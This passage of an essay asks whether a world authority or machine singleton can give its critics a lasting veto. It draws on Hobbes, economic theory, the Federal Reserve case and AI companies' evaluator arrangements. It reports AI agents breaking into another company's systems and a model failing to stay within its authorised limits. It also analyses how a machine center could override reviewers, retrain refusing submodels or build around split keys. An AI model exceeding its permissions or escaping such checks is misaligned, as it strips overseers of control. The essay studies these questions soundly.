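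But NASA's wish to have two suppliers may also have made it slower to criticise one of them. When the administrator, Bill Nelson, announced the decision in August 2024, he recalled that NASA had lost two shuttles because information could not come forward, and he suggested that the agency had learned from this. But in an investigation that NASA published in February 2026, some staff said that managers had dismissed views that did not suit the outcome they wanted. Jared Isaacman, by then the administrator, was more troubled by the leadership and decision-making than by the faulty hardware. He said that the aim of having two suppliers had influenced engineering decisions. Even so, the doubters had prevailed on the most important question, which was whether the astronauts should return in the capsule.

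The reviewers could build a rival climate model, which would cost little compared with the spraying. A full rival programme is impossible because everyone shares one atmosphere, but a separate team could prepare another way of coping with the heat. The center could undermine either effort by choosing the rival's staff, withholding data or deciding for itself which programme had done better.

### Replacing the center

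Only the power to replace the center secures the fifth step, a change of decider. This power can fail even when the law is clear. In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Outsiders still disagree about whether the directors were right. Either way, they had the legal power to keep him out, but using it would have left the company with almost no staff.

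A singleton could make itself just as hard to replace by training no successors, or only successors who share its beliefs. In the spraying example, reviewers who could remove the planners would also need someone who knew how to wind the programme down safely. Replacement is also a poor remedy for a single honest mistake, because it would lose whatever the planners did well. It makes more sense when the same people keep making mistakes and rejecting correct warnings.

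### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside critics work among their staff. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down the improvement of its models. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Sam Altman said OpenAI would "do the same" and promised more information soon, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

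In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. It also said that it remained responsible for the safety of its models.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, though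 the company can insist on narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. CNA did not report comparable terms for OpenAI, but said both companies had earlier sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared for their trade secrets.

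METR thus has good access to information and a secure way to report its findings to both the company and the public. It relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it free model access and tokens. Its position is less secure, because Anthropic chooses its evaluators. The terms CNA describes do not give METR the power to delay a training run, require a test, block a release or remove anyone, so its criticism remains advisory.

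Advice of this kind has had some effect. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an Anthropic risk report and said it expected the company to revise the public report as the second version anticipated. But a company gives up much less by correcting a document than by stopping a training run.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on 5 November, was a harder test of the relationship. METR had spent about eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. The report included these conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most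 informative. METR was able to disclose the redactions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

Anthropic did not always hide so much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of four companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, noted hardly any redactions that mattered to its conclusions. The later study examined what was making research faster, which competitors would like to know. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help others go faster and so increase the danger. He also said that the later study had begun well before the September pledge and was separate from it. His argument may well be right, but outsiders cannot judge it without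 seeing the evidence.

METR and Anthropic also differed over a warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy requires extra safeguards when its models pass certain thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. METR also thought that the public report had understated how fast progress was speeding up, as KSL reported. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

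Anthropic makes the decision about the threshold, and McCandlish promised that the company would soon publish an analysis of where it stood. The Columbia board similarly wanted to stop the shuttle's managers from deciding what counted as an anomaly, because a safety rule cannot restrain people who can decide that it does not apply.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks. But bank inspectors work for agencies that can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice or remove the people responsible. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei had earlier proposed a government agency able to block or withdraw AI models that pose unacceptable risks. Without such an agency, METR depends on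 the readers of its reports to act. In November those readers included investors, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and some investors may have seen the company moving twice as fast as good news.

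## Whether a single authority can give power away for good

Suppose the world authority in the spraying example agrees to give its reviewers a real veto. It passes a law that forbids anyone to alter the atmosphere without the reviewers' consent, and includes a clause that bars anyone from ever repealing the law. A year later the reviewers veto the spraying. The authority still trusts its climate model, so it repeals the clause and then the rest of the law.

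The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that no sovereign could rule out taking back power it had given away. In chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651), *Of Civil Laws*, he argued that whoever makes the laws of a state is not subject to them. A sovereign that dislikes a law can repeal it, and someone who can be free whenever he likes is free already. If you promise your neighbour not to build a wall, you need her permission to go back on it, but you can release yourself from a promise made only to yourself, because "he that can bind, can release". Hobbes applied this to assemblies as well as kings, so the authority would not escape the problem by becoming a parliament.

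Officials' loyalty could be a further obstacle. In *Laws Living and Armed*, a study of Hobbes's legal theory, Wagner reads Hobbes as giving subjects a duty to keep the sovereign's power absolute even if the sovereign tried to legislate otherwise. Officials who felt such a duty to the world authority would ignore the reviewers' veto, perhaps before the authority had asked them to.

Hobbes's argument is about what a sovereign is obliged to do, which doesn't settle what a sovereign will do. People often keep promises that nobody could force them to keep. Whether the authority would keep a promise to give up power depends partly on what it would lose by breaking it.

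### Power on loan

The economists George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy made a similar argument about companies in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999). Aghion and Tirole had supposed that a boss could give a subordinate the formal right to decide. Baker and colleagues thought this impossible inside a firm, where decision rights are "loaned, not owned". The boss may announce that the head of sales now decides whom to hire, but he can still cancel any appointment she makes, and no court will stop him.

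The boss may keep his word anyway because it pays. As long as the head of sales believes that her decisions will stand, she puts more work into them. If he overrules her once, she stops believing it, and he loses the extra work from then on. Let *G* be what he gains each year from delegation, *L* what he would lose by letting the present decision stand, and *r* the yearly rate at which he discounts the future. A gain of *G* every year is worth *G*/*r* today, so he keeps the promise only if

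G ≥ r × L

At a discount rate of 10%, he will accept a loss of 5 if delegation gains him at least 0.5 a year. To accept a loss of 100, he would need a gain of 10 a year.

Baker and colleagues studied a boss who may block projects that subordinates propose, whereas here the critic blocks what the center proposes. The temptation to take back the power is much the same. Suppose that one plan like those in the earlier example comes up each year. The critic's veto raises the average payoff from 2 to 5.8, and the center would lose that yearly gain of 3.8 if the critic stopped working once overruled. At a discount rate of 10%, the gain is worth 38 today. The center will therefore accept a veto that it thinks will lose it 10, the value of an ordinary good plan, but not one that it thinks will lose it 100. By analogy, a promise to obey critics is weakest where the center thinks most is at stake. A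 center with a false model may also be wrong about the stakes, and could value the spraying at 100 when the programme would really lose 300.

A machine planning for the next thousand years would give more weight to future gains, which would make it more reliable only when the vetoed plan has no lasting benefits of similar size. At a discount rate of 1%, the gain of 3.8 a year is worth 380, so the center would obey a veto that it thought would lose it 100. But patience also raises the apparent value of a plan with lasting benefits. A programme that seems to bring in 10 a year forever appears to be worth 100 at a rate of 10% and 1,000 at a rate of 1%. The center would override a veto of that programme at either rate, because 10 a year is more than 3.8 a year.

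Whether the promise holds also depends on how the critics respond to a betrayal. The head of sales punishes the boss by working less. Unless they became discouraged, reviewers who care only about the monsoon would probably keep looking for errors as hard as before, so the center would lose little by overruling them. Their devotion to the common goal makes their advice more honest but also makes it easier for the center to break a promise to obey them.

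Baker and colleagues point out that what the boss knows also affects the temptation. A boss who examines every decision can pick out the ones that would harm him most, while one who doesn't look knows only that delegation benefits him on average. A center might therefore protect its critics' veto by never studying the plans they had stopped. It can't do that with the spraying programme, because it designed the programme and already has an opinion of it.

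Baker and colleagues' solution is to transfer ownership. If the company turns a division into a separate firm and sells it, the old boss can't overrule the new owner, because courts outside the company will protect her property. The world authority could likewise give the reviewers the only factory that makes the particles, but it controls the courts and could seize the factory or build another.

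### What the English Crown gained by losing control

A ruler may have good reason to want to make a promise it can't break. In 1672 Charles II stopped repaying most of what he owed to London's bankers. Lenders who expect such treatment lend less or charge higher interest, so a king's freedom to default can leave him poorer.

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that England solved this problem after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when William and Mary replaced James II, through new institutions that let the government commit credibly to respecting property rights. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the law, and many members of Parliament had property to protect. A king who wanted to cheat his lenders would have to overcome Parliament's opposition. On this account, the Crown could borrow more because it had less power to break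 its promises.

A center might similarly gain from giving its critics a veto. In the example based on Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate searched nearly twice as hard once her boss could no longer overrule her. Provinces might also cooperate more willingly with the spraying if they knew someone other than the center could stop it.

The economic historians Sussman and Yafeh challenged the evidence in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt* (2006). They found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution of 1688 and moved with Dutch rates. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. In an earlier working paper, they reported that the extra interest lenders demanded for the risk of lending to Britain had even risen in the decades after 1688.

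They attribute part of this to wars and instability, so rates might have been even higher without the reforms. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) defends the revolution's importance, but on the basis of different constitutional reforms from the ones North and Weingast emphasize. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run. That delay would still be a problem for a center that gave up power to win trust, because it might wait forty years for its reward and could change its mind at any time before then.

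The English case also shows little about how a sole authority could bind itself, though North and Weingast do give a ruler a reason to want to. William had arrived with a Dutch army, and Parliament had just accepted the replacement of one king and could threaten another. The Crown found its promises hard to break because Parliament, a rival, already had power over it.

### How durable is the Federal Reserve's independence?

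The United States has tried several times to put control of its money beyond the reach of its politicians. Its current central bank, the Federal Reserve, sets interest rates, which governments usually want low, especially before elections. The bank's governors serve fourteen-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". They are decision-makers more than critics, but they have a power that an impatient government can't easily take back, which is what the reviewers would want.

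The majority opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) recounts the earlier attempts. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that the currency became almost worthless. It realised it would have to "tie its own hands", so it chartered the Bank of North America, whose directors answered only to private stockholders. The bank's national charter lapsed in 1789. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and let that charter expire in 1811. In 1816 it chartered the Second Bank, where the president could appoint and remove only five of the 25 directors. President Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to extend that charter in 1832, and voters easily re-elected him.

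Congress therefore twice freed itself from limits it had placed on its own power, and Jackson did it for Congress the third time. In 1811 Congress didn't have to break a promise, because the promise had an end date. The Court blames Jackson for much of the damage done by the five financial panics that followed, the last in 1907. Economic historians might divide the blame differently, but if the Court is right, the country took about eighty years to correct that mistake. The voters who kept Jackson in office used the kind of power Popper recommended to help remove another check.

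Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913. No president tried to dismiss a governor until August 2025, when Donald Trump announced that he was removing Lisa Cook over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before she joined the board. Trump wanted lower interest rates. Cook denied the allegation, called it a pretext and sued. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), a district court ordered on 9 September 2025 that she keep her post during the case, and six days later an appeals court refused to suspend the order.

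On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court also refused, by five votes to four. It held that courts can review a president's reasons for removing a governor, that he must first tell her what the evidence is and let her respond, and that the law protecting governors is constitutional. The Court was further from abolishing that protection than the vote suggests. Only one dissenter, Clarence Thomas, was ready to strike the law down if he had to decide the question. Samuel Alito, whom Neil Gorsuch joined, and Amy Coney Barrett objected mainly that the Court was deciding too much too early.

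The Court gave other agencies less protection on the same day, ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* that a president may dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. Associated Press' *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) reports that this overturned a unanimous decision that had stood for 91 years, and that its logic extends to the agencies responsible for labour relations and consumer safety. Congress had not repealed the laws that protected these officials. A power can therefore disappear even if the body that granted it still wants it to exist, because another body decides what the constitution allows.

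The president also kept trying to remove Cook. The Court had said in a footnote that he could try again if he gave her notice and an opportunity to respond. In October he set up a committee to hear the allegations against her. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026), its three members were his top economic adviser, an official he had appointed to run another agency, and his choice for labour secretary. On 17 November Cook's lawyers said that she would not attend, because the committee appeared to have been "designed to obscure a predetermined decision". According to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026), the White House had by then moved the hearing to 14 December. The courts have yet to decide whether the allegations are true and whether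 they would justify dismissing her.

Even an unsuccessful threat can weaken an independent body. The Supreme Court warned that if any past misstep could serve as a pretext for dismissal, a governor would consider that risk when voting. The Federal Reserve has not simply given in, though. The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry* reports that it raised interest rates in September 2026 under Kevin Warsh, the chairman Trump had appointed that year. A single decision doesn't show how the governors would have voted without the threat to one of them.

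Congress delegated the Federal Reserve's power and can still revoke it. The Supreme Court says that Congress could allow a president to dismiss governors at will, and the Congressional Research Service lists this among Congress's options. The power has lasted because no single person can revoke it. Both houses of Congress would have to pass a bill, and the president would have to sign it unless two thirds of each house overrode his veto. Hobbes's argument still applies to Congress and the president acting together, but the president alone is not the sovereign and can't release himself from the law. A world republic could protect its reviewers in the same way, but a dictator or a machine with undivided control could not, because either could repeal the protection alone.

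### Two decisions by AI companies

AI companies have also promised to restrain themselves. Anthropic once pledged in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

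The outside pressure came from those competitors, who might have overtaken Anthropic during a pause. In Baker and colleagues' terms, keeping the promise had come to look worse for the company than breaking it. Anthropic could reasonably argue that pausing alone would only help less careful companies, so its decision may have been right. But the pledge failed when keeping it would have hurt the company most, as Baker and colleagues' condition predicts. Anthropic had written the policy and could release itself from it.

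Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had decided in September 2026 to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. A defender of advisory criticism would hope to see a company give up a product launch, as OpenAI did, because of what its own testers had found.

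But OpenAI faced outside pressure to be careful. Its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July. By the end of September a senator and the Federal Trade Commission were investigating, and OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after another incident. It also had commercial reasons to release the model, since its rivals were releasing new ones that month. The tests alone may have persuaded OpenAI's managers, or the managers may have feared what the investigators would do after another accident. OpenAI can still release the model later.

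A singleton could keep a pledge like Anthropic's more easily, because it would have no competitors to lose ground to during a pause. But there would also be no senator or regulator above it to penalize it for breaking the pledge.

### Splitting the keys inside a machine

A machine singleton might be able to build restraints into itself that a human ruler could not. For example, it could design the spraying aircraft to take off only after receiving a secret code, and divide that code among several submodels.

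The cryptographer Adi Shamir described a way to do this in 1979. In its simplest form, the code is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each submodel knows one other point on the line. Any two submodels can combine their points to draw the line and read off the code, but one submodel alone can't, because lines through its point cross the axis at every possible height. With a more complicated curve, the designer can require three or more submodels.

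The mathematics prevents a submodel with too few pieces from recovering the code, but it doesn't stop the center from reading every submodel's memory, retraining the ones that refuse, or building aircraft that don't require a code. Submodels that are copies of one another will also tend to approve the same mistakes.

Separate hardware would make interference harder. Each key-holder could run on its own computer, in its own building with its own power supply, and its core instructions could sit in memory that nobody can rewrite remotely. The center would then have to send machines to break in, which other parts of the system might notice. But the center would still control the factories, so it could leave the key-holders alone and build a second fleet.

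The center could also give up a power by destroying what it needs to exercise it. Hobbes's argument concerns laws, which a sovereign can always repeal, but repealing an order to dismantle a factory does not rebuild the factory. If the center scrapped its aircraft and erased the designs, it could not spray for some time, whatever it later decided. A very capable center could presumably design new aircraft fairly quickly, so this too would limit its power only temporarily.

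Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could make institutions last far longer than any have so far. Human institutions change partly because their members die, successors want different things, and people argue over what the founders meant. Finnveden and colleagues propose several remedies:

- The institution stores its goals digitally in many places, so that it can repair a damaged copy from the others.
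- It keeps copies of minds that understand what the founders wanted, and restarts them to ask about situations the founders did not foresee.
- AI systems carry out the institution's work, and the institution can return them to an earlier state if their goals begin to drift.

They think such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions, and possibly trillions, of years if it had enough power to defend itself. They argue that this is feasible if people learn to build AI systems that reliably pursue a chosen goal, but they do not claim that it will happen.

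The goal need not be a bad one. The founders could build the institution as a machine whose goal includes keeping the reviewers' veto. This answers Hobbes better than an unrepealable law does, because the founders would be binding a machine and not themselves. The machine could still repeal the law that grants the veto, but it would not do so if its goal really included keeping the veto.

But the same methods could also preserve mistakes. Suppose the founders' copies think that the old rainfall records are worthless. Each time the institution restarts them to ask about the spraying, they will approve it. If a later version of the center has begun to trust the records, a reset might erase what it has learned. The designers could try to fix the machine's goals while leaving it free to change its beliefs, but they would then have to decide whether a rule such as "disregard unreliable records"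 is a goal or a belief. They would also be making the veto permanent without knowing how good the reviewers of the distant future would be.

An essay in Palladium, a magazine about politics and technology, argues that no singleton could remain united for long. A large system has to divide its work among parts, which then compete for space and resources. Their practical interests would conflict even if they agreed on ultimate values, the essay argues, and a world power has no outside enemy to force them to cooperate. Even a machine's data centres on the two coasts of America might end up fighting each other. If the essay is right, enforcement would return even if nobody had planned it, because the parts could block one another, though perhaps only by fighting.

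The essay's evidence comes mainly from human minds and states, which nobody can copy, inspect or reset. It also relies on theorems by Kurt Gödel and others about what formal systems can't prove about themselves. The theorems make it hard to prove that a machine will always trust its own successors. But people cooperate all the time without such proofs, and the theorems don't imply that the data centres would go to war.

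### Is it still a singleton?

If the center splits the keys but can take the reviewers' key back whenever it likes, their criticism is advisory again. If it can't take the key back, it has a rival inside the system that can stop it against its will.

Hobbes accepted the second half of this. In an earlier chapter of *Leviathan*, he wrote that a sovereign's grant of one of its essential powers is void unless the sovereign explicitly renounces sovereignty itself. So he thought a sovereign could give its power away for good only by ceasing to be the sovereign.

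Bostrom's definition of a singleton is less strict, since it covers even a democratic world republic. Suppose the reviewers' only power is to block atmospheric programmes, and both they and the center obey a court that settles disputes about what counts as one. The world is still a singleton, but its highest agency is now the center, reviewers and court together, rather than the center alone. Hobbes's argument applies to the three together, and they could abolish the veto if they all agreed.

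Suppose that there is no court, or that the center no longer obeys it, and that the reviewers can defend their key by force. If the two sides cannot agree about the spraying, only force will settle the dispute. Neither side is supreme, so by Bostrom's definition the singleton has ended, at least until one of them wins. Reviewers holding the same key can therefore be part of a singleton in quiet times and a rival power in a crisis. The difference depends on whether both sides would obey a procedure for settling disputes, which may not become clear until one of them badly wants to disobey it.

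A natural reply is that power can be divided among parts that share a goal. Two officers may both have to turn a key before a missile can launch, but they are not rival powers, because both want to launch only on a genuine order. Similarly, a singleton's planners and reviewers could all want to cool the planet without causing a famine. Requiring the reviewers' approval would protect that goal from the planners' mistakes.

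This reply shows that divided control need not be a struggle between enemies. It also explains why a well-meaning center might hand out keys before any dispute arose. But the reviewers need their key most when the center sincerely believes a false model. Such a center would see the veto as a mistake that was keeping hundreds of millions of people in dangerous heat. Because the reviewers share its goals, it would conclude that they would thank it later for taking the key away, and this would give it a reason to overrule them.

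The reply works better if the shared goals include respect for the veto itself. For example, Bostrom describes a singleton held together by a moral code instead of a government, and that code could include a rule against overruling the reviewers. David Blunkett obeyed the judges on murderers' sentences while still disagreeing with them. A center with the same attitude would ground the aircraft even though it was sure the reviewers were wrong. It would also obey when the reviewers really were wrong to stop something, but only as long as it didn't decide that the rule had been a mistake.

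The reviewers may not need permanent power. If the center needed two years to build a fleet that could fly without their key, it would have the results of an independent check on its climate model long before it could overrule them. But if it still believed its own model after two years, it would start spraying.
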